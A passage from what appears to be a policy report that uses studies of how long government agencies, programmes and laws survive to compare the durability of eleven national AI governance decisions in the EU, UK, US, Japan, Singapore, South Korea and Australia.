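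Explaining a decision by an agency's duties or clients risks hindsight, because it is easy to find one that fits once the decision is known. The labels at least commit a forecaster in advance. India offers a fair test of the two approaches. If the appeal judges agree that training is lawful without payment, a forecaster who relied on the label would expect the department to drop the royalty and let developers train for free. A forecaster who looked at the department's clients would expect it to keep some form of payment, perhaps at a lower rate, because Indian publishers will still be asking for one.

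## Statistics on how long laws, programmes and agencies last

The national cases are too few to show how often governments normally reverse their decisions. Political scientists have studied much larger samples from other fields, including hundreds of American agencies and about 2,000 federal programmes. Those samples are big enough to test whether insulation, divided power and elections matter as much as the theories predict.

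### The chance of ending in a given year

Most of this work uses survival analysis, which estimates the hazard rate, the chance that an agency will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Some agencies still exist when the data stop, so their full lifetimes are unknown. Leaving them out, or treating them as closed on the last day, would make lifetimes look too short. Survival analysis keeps them and counts only the years that researchers observed. For example, an agency that opened at the start of 1991 and was still open when the data stopped at the end of 1997 adds seven years without a closure.

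Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tracked 426 American agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, of which 251, or 59%, had ended by the close of 1997. His records cover about 6,550 combined years of operation, so roughly 3.8% of agencies ended each year on average. If that rate were constant, two-thirds of new agencies would last ten years and one in seven would last fifty. Nearly nine in ten would last three years, so surviving since 2023 does not set an AI body apart from ordinary agencies.

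Older research made government agencies seem almost permanent. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) examined agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found only 27 closures among 421. It missed agencies that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it undercounted closures. A study of only the AI rules in force today would similarly overstate how long such rules last, because it would leave out President Biden's order and Australia's guardrails.

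Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it, or if its name, location and functions all changed. An ended agency's work usually continued elsewhere. When the United States created its Drug Enforcement Administration, four narcotics agencies disappeared, although the government was doing more to enforce drug laws. Closures therefore overstate how much policy governments abandon. The count can also miss changes, since an agency that drops its main task but keeps its name counts as surviving. Britain's AI Security Institute has changed its name and department, so it survived under this definition only if its shift from safety to security was not a change of function.

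### What insulation adds

Congress insulates an agency by limiting the president's control over its staff, budget or structure. In a second study, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) used nearly the same agencies to estimate how much each kind of limit adds to an agency's life.

| Feature | Share of agencies with it | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
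|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 42% | 20 to 30 points higher than if the executive created it |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | 9% | About 60%, against 20% without the exemption |
| Heads serve fixed terms | 14% | About 35%, against 25% |
| Appointments must balance the parties | 5% | More than twice as high |

The result for fixed terms has the weakest statistical support. The result for budget review is based on 39 agencies, a mixed group that includes Amtrak, the Federal Election Commission and the Congressional Research Service.

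Lewis estimates that an agency run by a plain commission lasts about half as long as a similar agency with a single head. If the commissioners also serve fixed terms and must come from both parties, the agency lasts about two and a half times as long as the single-headed one. These estimates come from a period when presidents mostly respected fixed terms. President Trump dismissed two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in January 2025, which is a reason to doubt that fixed terms will protect agencies as well in future.

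Insulated agencies may last because they are harder to abolish. Lewis thinks that is only part of the reason, because agencies with fixed terms and party balance also live longer, and those features don't make abolition any harder. He argues that an agency the president can't steer stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. He assumed this link because he had no measure of the agencies' policies.

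Insulating agencies from political control also makes policy harder to coordinate later. In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate the nation's waterways because he thought transport should not be a "political football". As president he found transport policy incoherent and came to support a single department under his own control.

### Changes of party and the age of an agency

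Agencies are most at risk when their opponents win elections, whether or not they are insulated. In his first study, Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of ending is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the president in office at its founding. The risk roughly doubles when one party controls both the White House and Congress, even if that party founded the agency, because closing an agency then takes less bargaining.

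The risk is highest when full control passes from one party to the other. Lewis adds the separate effects and reports an increase of 236%, but effects multiply in this kind of model, and multiplying his estimates gives a risk nearly five times the baseline. The table applies both calculations to an agency with an illustrative baseline risk of 3% a year.

| Who holds power | Risk in one year | Chance of ending within four years |
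|---|---|---|
| Founding party's president, divided government | 3% | 11% |
| Opposing party's president, divided government | 5% | 19% |
| Founding party controls everything | 6% | 22% |
| Opposing party controls everything | 10% to 15% | 34% to 48% |

Even in the worst case, an agency is more likely than not to survive a presidential term. Outlasting one hostile president is therefore meaningful evidence that an AI body is durable, but an ordinary agency would probably survive too.

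An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk is low in the first year, peaks at around the fifth and then declines. Their explanation is that politicians mostly learn about an agency from its rare public failures, and that closing one is expensive and hard to undo, so they wait for more evidence. Another possible reason for the low early risk is that the coalition that founded the agency is still in office. Some earlier scholars had argued instead that new agencies are the most fragile, because they haven't yet built up supporters among the people they serve.

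If AI bodies follow the American pattern, those founded in late 2023 will face their greatest risk of being abolished around 2028, the year of the next US presidential election. The estimate is rough, because in some of Carpenter and Lewis's models the risk peaks closer to the twelfth year.

Budget deficits protected agencies, even though politicians usually defend closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, transfers and deals with the legislators who support it. In the models, an agency that always faced a large deficit was over 15 percentage points more likely to last fifty years than one that always faced a surplus. A government short of money may therefore be more likely to leave its AI institute open and underfunded than to close it, and survival figures would not show the underfunding.

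### Programmes and laws

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, examines what happens to programmes, the individual schemes that agencies run. The research covered all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Programmes were often cut, altered or closed, and more often when control of Congress had passed from one party to the other. Closures rose sharply in President Reagan's first year. The researchers separated closures from restructurings, much as this report separates reversed from amended decisions, and both responded to changes in who held power.

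Evidence on laws is less favourable to the idea that shared authority produces lasting decisions. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008), a study of when Congress amends significant laws, found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at enactment also affected the chance of amendment, as did later politics and court decisions.

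Maltzman and Shipan's result and Tsebelis's veto theory can both be true, because they concern division at different times. In Tsebelis's theory, division in the current government stops it from changing existing law. Maltzman and Shipan's result is about division when a law is passed, which leads each side to accept terms it dislikes and may try to improve later. The evidence on agencies supports Tsebelis's theory, since fewer close under divided government. But Lewis found that divided government at an agency's founding made no detectable difference to how long it lasted.

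A joint lead should therefore protect a decision for as long as both ministries keep their veto. A compromise they wrote together could be unusually vulnerable to change once the veto ends. But a law that legislators amend often may keep its core provisions, as South Korea's AI law has so far.

### The record of productivity commissions

These figures leave out productivity commissions because Lewis excluded bodies whose only function is to advise. The nearest case on his list is the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied new technologies for Congress. It was exempt from White House budget review, one of the features linked to long life, but the exemption protected it only from presidents. Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and closed the office the next year, saying this would save money. Many of them also resented its expansion into subjects such as health care.

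New Zealand's Productivity Commission resembled Australia's. Parliament created it by statute in 2010, under a National government that depended on ACT, a small free-market party that had pressed for it. The Commission opened in 2011 and continued through six years of Labour-led government. In 2023 ACT joined a new National-led coalition, which agreed to close the Commission and use its funding for a Ministry for Regulation. It closed at the end of February 2024, after almost 13 years.

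Party labels would have misled a forecaster here, since a model like Lewis's would have rated the Commission at greater risk under Labour than under National. The Commission's founders closed it because they preferred an arrangement in which a minister directs the work. New Zealand's parliament has one chamber, and a coalition with a majority can repeal an Act quickly, so the statute gave little protection. The Commission also paid no grants and issued no licences, so few people outside it stood to lose money when it closed.

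Australia's Productivity Commission was founded in 1998, but it descends from the Tariff Board of 1921, through the Industries Assistance Commission and the Industry Commission. Lewis's method might count three closures in that sequence, while a historian would see one function that governments have kept for a century and adapted as their economic policy changed.

Whether an advisory body survives is a separate question from what happens to its advice. *Pro-Productivity Institutions*, a 2017 OECD working paper by Andrea Renda and Sean Dougherty, compared ten such bodies, including New Zealand's. It concluded that a well-designed body can improve policy debate if it has enough money, skilled staff and a broad remit. Bodies outside government had more freedom to challenge vested interests and think beyond the next election, while those inside could experiment and adjust more easily. The comparison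 supports independence as a way to get better advice, but by 2024 New Zealand's independent body no longer existed.

The share of recommendations that governments accept is a poor measure of influence. In 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission advised against a copyright exception that ministers had already ruled out, and this measure would count that advice as a success. Two earlier inquiries are more informative. In 2011 the Commission proposed a national disability insurance scheme, which parliament enacted in 2013. The scheme has survived two changes of government, partly because hundreds of thousands of people now rely on it. In 2016 the Commission recommended an American-style fair use rule for copyright, but creators campaigned against it and no government has adopted it.

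### Scores for national AI governance

None of these studies covers AI. Two comparisons from 2026 do, but they assess what governments have in place at one date.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with seven countries: China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It scores all of each one's official instruments together, from statutes to funding programmes and voluntary guidance, and ties every score to a particular provision. The criteria include whether the responsible institutions can carry out their commitments and what protection people affected by AI receive. Prabhakar and colleagues stress that regulators with overlapping mandates need a workable way to coordinate. They also state that the framework measures policy as written and does not estimate enforcement or outcomes.

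*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several other countries, assesses how ready 24 countries are for frontier AI. It uses 22 indicators in six groups and draws on public information up to 31 August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation, compliance checks and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference warns against reading the results as a ranking.

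The gap between institutions and incident reporting fits the national cases. A government can set up an office quickly, but a reporting system needs companies to cooperate and usually a law to compel them. A country can therefore gain a good score for institutions with little effort and lose it easily.

Both comparisons measure whether responsible institutions exist and are ready to act. They do not measure whether an industry ministry or a justice ministry leads, or whether either can block the other, so a country could move copyright from one to the other and look just as well prepared. They also do not measure durability. Biden's order would probably have earned the United States credit for testing and reporting duties in December 2024, a month before President Trump revoked it.

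Repeated scoring could help with this. Prabhakar and colleagues record which instruments they included and the date their search ended. If they or others repeat the scoring every year, comparing the editions would show which provisions disappeared, which ones governments weakened, and whether those based on statutes lasted longer. After a few years, the comparisons would provide the kind of data that Lewis had for agencies.

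### Applying American figures elsewhere

The main statistical work on why agencies end uses data from the United States, as Greasley and Hanretty (2016) point out. American presidents and legislators are elected separately and often oppose each other. In Britain, Australia and New Zealand, the government normally comes from the majority in the lower house, so a statute probably protects an agency less there than Lewis's estimates suggest.

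Parliamentary governments protect policies in other ways. Lewis cites Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell, who suggest that majority parties deliver a policy's benefits early, spread them widely and help the beneficiaries to organise. He also cites Michael Thies, who found that coalition partners place junior ministers in each other's departments to check that they carry out agreed policies. For AI, a coalition could give an industry minister a deputy from the party that holds the justice ministry. This would be a weaker check than a joint lead, since the deputy could report on the minister but not block the minister's decisions.

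Lewis's data are also old, covering agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and few of those agencies regulated anything that changed as quickly as AI models do. Frontier AI rules may need amending for purely technical reasons, so amendments will be a less reliable sign of political trouble than they were for the laws that Maltzman and Shipan studied.

Congress may give strong protection mainly to agencies with broad support, which might have lasted without it. Lewis controlled for the type of work, the size of the agency and the politics at its founding, and the effect of insulation remained. He also wanted to measure each agency's support among the groups it serves but had no figures, and this missing factor is the one most likely to make his result misleading.

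A better test would use a change in legal protection that was unrelated to an agency's popularity. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling came close to providing one. Until then, American presidents could often abolish agencies by submitting a plan that took effect unless Congress objected. The Court struck down the kind of congressional veto on which this system relied, and the president's power lapsed. Agencies that Congress had not protected became harder to close. If their closures fell more sharply than those of agencies the plans could never abolish, legal protection itself would explain the difference. Lewis's models were not designed to make that comparison.

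## The decisions compared on one measure of durability

Nobody has records of AI decisions on the scale of Lewis's records of American agencies, but the national cases allow a small comparison. Durability here is the number of months a decision lasted. The count starts when a government publishes a proposal or policy, or when a rule becomes law, even if its duties begin later. For Singapore it starts when the exception took effect, two months after parliament passed it. The count ends when the government drops, reverses or postpones the decision. A plus sign means the decision still stood on 5 December 2026.

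| Decision | Area | Arrangement | Legal form | Start | Outcome | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's copyright exception | Data | Rights lead ministry | Statute | May 2018 | Kept | 102+ |
| Singapore's copyright exception | Data | Rights lead ministry | Statute | Nov 2021 | Kept | 60+ |
| UK AI Security Institute | Frontier | Economic lead ministry, then centre of government | Executive decision | Nov 2023 | Kept, renamed and moved | 37+ |
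| EU duties on general-purpose models | Frontier | Parliament and Council jointly | EU regulation | Aug 2024 | Kept | 28+ |
| EU high-risk duties | High-risk | Parliament and Council jointly | EU regulation | Aug 2024 | Postponed | 24 |
| Australia's disclosure duty for automated decisions | High-risk | Rights lead ministry | Statute | Dec 2024 | Kept; starts 10 December 2026 | 24+ |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Frontier and high-risk | Economic lead ministry | Statute | Jan 2025 | Amended, core kept | 22+ |
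| UK preference for an opt-out | Data | Joint lead | Consultation paper | Dec 2024 | Dropped | 15 |
| Australia's guardrails | High-risk | Economic lead ministry | Consultation paper | Sept 2024 | Dropped | 15 |
| US executive order on AI | Frontier | Centre of government | Executive order | Oct 2023 | Reversed | 15 |
| Australia's refusal of a copyright exception | Data | Rights lead ministry | Ministerial statement | Oct 2025 | Not withdrawn | 13+ |

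The last entry is the most debatable. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, a law firm's note on the Prime Minister's July 2026 speech, treated the refusal as still in place. It listed three models under consultation, including a voluntary regime, which would presumably leave the present rule unchanged. By November, the Digital Creators Coalition wrote that the government "appears to have reversed" itself, and its list of options had licensing quotas in place of the voluntary regime. The News/Media Alliance (2026) called the proposals an exception "in all but name". IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) also described them as an exemption.

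Collective licensing doesn't plainly contradict the refusal, because the Attorney-General's Department said in the refusal itself that it would examine a paid collective licensing framework. The table lists the refusal as still standing because the government hasn't withdrawn it and the law hasn't changed. Anyone who thinks the refusal ended when the confidential papers became public would enter 11 months instead.

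The end of the guardrails is also a matter of judgement, because the December 2025 plan left them out without saying so. The table treats them as abandoned, as New Kerala described them. Binding duties returned in November 2026 for frontier developers only, and Xinhua reported that the review behind them also asked ministers to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches. The table omits these duties because they are less than a month old and there is no bill for them.

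Three of the eleven decisions clearly meet every condition for durability: the Japanese and Singaporean exceptions and Britain's AI Security Institute. The two exceptions predate ChatGPT, and the Institute imposes no duties. Among newer binding rules, the EU's duties on general-purpose models come closest to meeting the conditions. The commissioner in charge changed in December 2024, and developers have had to comply since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine them only four months ago.

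### Differences by area and legal form

The table's oldest decision and its least settled one are both about data. Decisions on high-risk AI have the weakest record. On 5 December 2026 no government was enforcing any of the table's high-risk rules against companies. The EU had postponed its duties, South Korea had suspended fines and corrective orders, Australia's disclosure duty was five days from starting, and the guardrails had been dropped. For frontier AI, the EU's duties are the only ones a regulator can enforce, and they bind only a small number of developers.

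The outcomes differ more sharply by legal form. Six of the decisions are statutes or EU regulations, and no government has repealed any of them. Of the other five, three have ended. If the three endings had fallen at random among the eleven decisions, all three would have been in the group without a statute about 6% of the time (10 of 165 possible combinations). If the EU's postponement also counts as an ending, a split at least as uneven as the resulting one would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The link between statutes and survival is therefore suggestive, but it weakens considerably when that one case is coded differently.

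### Counting only enacted rules

Japan's exception has had 102 months in which to fail and Australia's refusal only 13, so this comparison divides the number of setbacks by the time observed. A setback is a decision that a government dropped, reversed or postponed. For example, economic ministries led three decisions, observed for a total of 74 months (15 for the guardrails, 37 for the Institute and 22 for the Korean Act). One setback in 74 months is 1.6 per ten years. This report counts the Institute under the type of ministry that ran it for most of its life.

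| Arrangement | All decisions | Per ten years | Enacted rules only | Per ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights lead ministry | 0 setbacks in 199 months | 0 | 0 in 186 months | 0 |
| Economic lead ministry | 1 in 74 months | 1.6 | 0 in 22 months | 0 |
| EU Parliament and Council | 1 in 52 months | 2.3 | 1 in 52 months | 2.3 |
| Joint lead | 1 in 15 months | 8 | No cases | – |
| Centre of government | 1 in 15 months | 8 | 1 in 15 months | 8 |

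With all eleven decisions included, rights ministries have the best record and the joint lead shares last place. Counting only enacted rules removes the two consultation papers, the Australian refusal and the Institute, which is an organisation. Economic ministries then tie with rights ministries. Their worse record came entirely from the guardrails, which never became law, and proposals are easy to drop whoever makes them. The joint lead drops out of the ranking because the two departments that shared one enacted nothing under it.

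Rights ministries' lead in the first ranking is also fragile, because it depends heavily on Japan and Singapore, which passed their exceptions before creators had organised against AI training. Without those two, and with Australia's refusal ending at 11 months, rights ministries would have one setback in 35 months, or 3.4 per ten years, about twice the rate for economic ministries.

### Do joint leads decide less and reverse less?

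The veto theory predicts that governments where agencies share the lead will make fewer decisions and reverse a smaller share of them. In Britain, two departments shared the lead on copyright and enacted no reform, whereas single ministries in Japan and Singapore got theirs through parliament. But Britain's technology department led alone on frontier AI and also produced no law.

The prediction about reversals is harder to test, because a joint lead that works as Tsebelis describes only preserves an older law, such as Britain's 1988 copyright statute, and produces no new decision to list in a table like this one.

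The EU is the closest case with enacted rules, because the Parliament and the Council must both agree to amend the AI Act. They kept every duty that already applied and postponed the high-risk duties, which hadn't started. This partly supports the view that rules last longer when several institutions can veto changes. But the postponement took only eight months to pass, because an approaching deadline gave both institutions a reason to agree. Tsebelis's model allows such quick change when everyone with a veto prefers it.

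### Do statutes outlast executive acts?

The six surviving statutes and regulations support this prediction, as do two Australian measures from late 2024 that dealt partly with automated decisions. The disclosure duty became law and still stands, but the guardrails, on which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment, did not become law.

The AI Security Institute is the main exception, having lasted 37 months and a change of governing party without a statute. Australia's voluntary AI safety standard also outlived the guardrails proposal that accompanied it, and White & Case's *Australian AI Update* lists it among the instruments that the government relied on before July 2026. Developers take part in both voluntarily, though. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's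 approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model, and the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

Such exceptions don't refute the prediction, because a statute could make a decision more likely to last without being necessary or sufficient. In *Small N's and Big Conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson pointed out that comparisons of a few cases often treat causes as if they always produced their effects. Drunk driving, for example, raises the risk of an accident, although many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober ones crash.

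A better objection is that no statute in the table has yet been tested by a government that opposes it. The parties now governing South Korea, Singapore and Japan all supported their countries' statutes, whereas Biden was succeeded by a president who had campaigned on revoking his order.

### Do rival bodies produce better evidence?

This prediction concerns what decision-makers know, so the number of months a decision survives can't test it. A better sign is a published fact that undercuts a rival body's position. For example, South Korea's Human Rights Commission pointed out that no system in the country had reached the computing threshold at which the science ministry's safety duties would begin. Australia's Productivity Commission found no modelling of how much investment a copyright exception would attract, although technology companies were treating the investment as obvious.

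Other evidence weakens the case that rivalry between agencies exposes a policy's flaws. The most damaging argument against Britain's opt-out came from Oliver Ilott, an official in the department that had proposed it, so a department sometimes exposes the flaws in its own proposal. In Australia, despite the rivalry, neither side estimated how much harm the guardrails would prevent, which was the largest gap in the evidence.

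Better evidence may not make a decision last longer. Japan's copyright exception, which a single agency designed, has lasted longest, while Australian copyright policy has had the most open argument between official bodies and is among the least settled. The most likely reason is that governments publish competing reports on questions already in dispute.

### Do centre-of-government offices settle disputes quickly and briefly?

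The American order fits the prediction well. President Biden assigned work to more than 50 federal bodies by signing it, and his successor revoked it the same way. Australia's Office of AI fits less well, because the Prime Minister who created it still has no copyright bill. White & Case described his July speech as a significant shift in policy, which suggests that a leader can change policy faster than his office can work out the details.

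Germany's position on the AI Act is the most informative case, though it has no row in the table because it was one government's vote and not a rule. The Chancellor's office settled the position within days, as predicted, but the decision outlasted the chancellor because it had gone into an EU regulation. So how long a decision lasts may depend on where the centre records it. A prime minister who uses the office to get a bill through parliament may leave a more lasting decision than one who uses it to issue instructions. Australia's planned laws on AI standards and frontier safety would test this if a later government opposed them.

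### Few cases and many possible causes

The eleven decisions differ in country, arrangement, legal form, area, age and cost to industry, and almost any of these differences could explain why a few ended. Arend Lijphart described this problem with comparative studies in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method* (1971) as too many variables and too few cases.

The sample is so small that luck matters a great deal. The seven enacted rules have lasted a combined 275 months, about 23 years, with one reversal. That is a reversal rate of roughly 4% a year, close to the 3.8% rate at which Lewis's agencies ended, but the match means little. The standard 95% interval around a single event, the range of true rates that the data can't rule out, runs from about 0.1% to 24% a year. A government would reverse such a rule once in 900 years at the lowest rate and once in four years at the highest.

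Seven of the eleven decisions are also still in force, so their durations are minimums. Apart from Japan's and Singapore's exceptions, none has lasted four years yet. If these decisions follow the pattern of American agencies, which are most at risk of being ended around their fifth year, most of the risk is still ahead. The two older exceptions account for 59% of the months in the enacted group, and their safest years came before anyone was campaigning to repeal them.

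Studying only the failures would also mislead by making a change of the person in charge look like the cause. All three decisions that ended did so after such a change: a new technology secretary in Britain, a new industry minister in Australia and a new president in the United States. But ten of the eleven decisions, all except the Australian refusal, have had a new person in charge, and six of those ten still stand with their timetables intact. Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) is the classic warning about this error. Scholars who had studied a few fast-growing countries concluded that repressing trade unions helped growth, but the relationship disappeared when Geddes added other developing countries.

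Politics may also determine both which arrangement a government chooses and whether its decisions last. The Korean Act passed almost unanimously, so it might have lasted under any ministry and in almost any legal form, while Biden issued his order in a country too divided to pass a general AI law. If governments write statutes mainly when there is broad political agreement and set up joint leads mainly when there isn't, then how long decisions last under each arrangement partly reflects how divided the country was.

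Lijphart advised looking for cases that are alike in most respects. The Australian pair of late 2024 shares a government and a subject, but the two measures differ in lead ministry, legal form and cost to companies, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered. The two EU rows are better matched, because the same institutions adopted both sets of duties in the same regulation and both are timed from the same day. Yet one set took effect on time and the other didn't, and neither the arrangement nor the legal form can explain the difference. The likelier reason is how much preparation each set needed before it could start, a factor missing from all four predictions.
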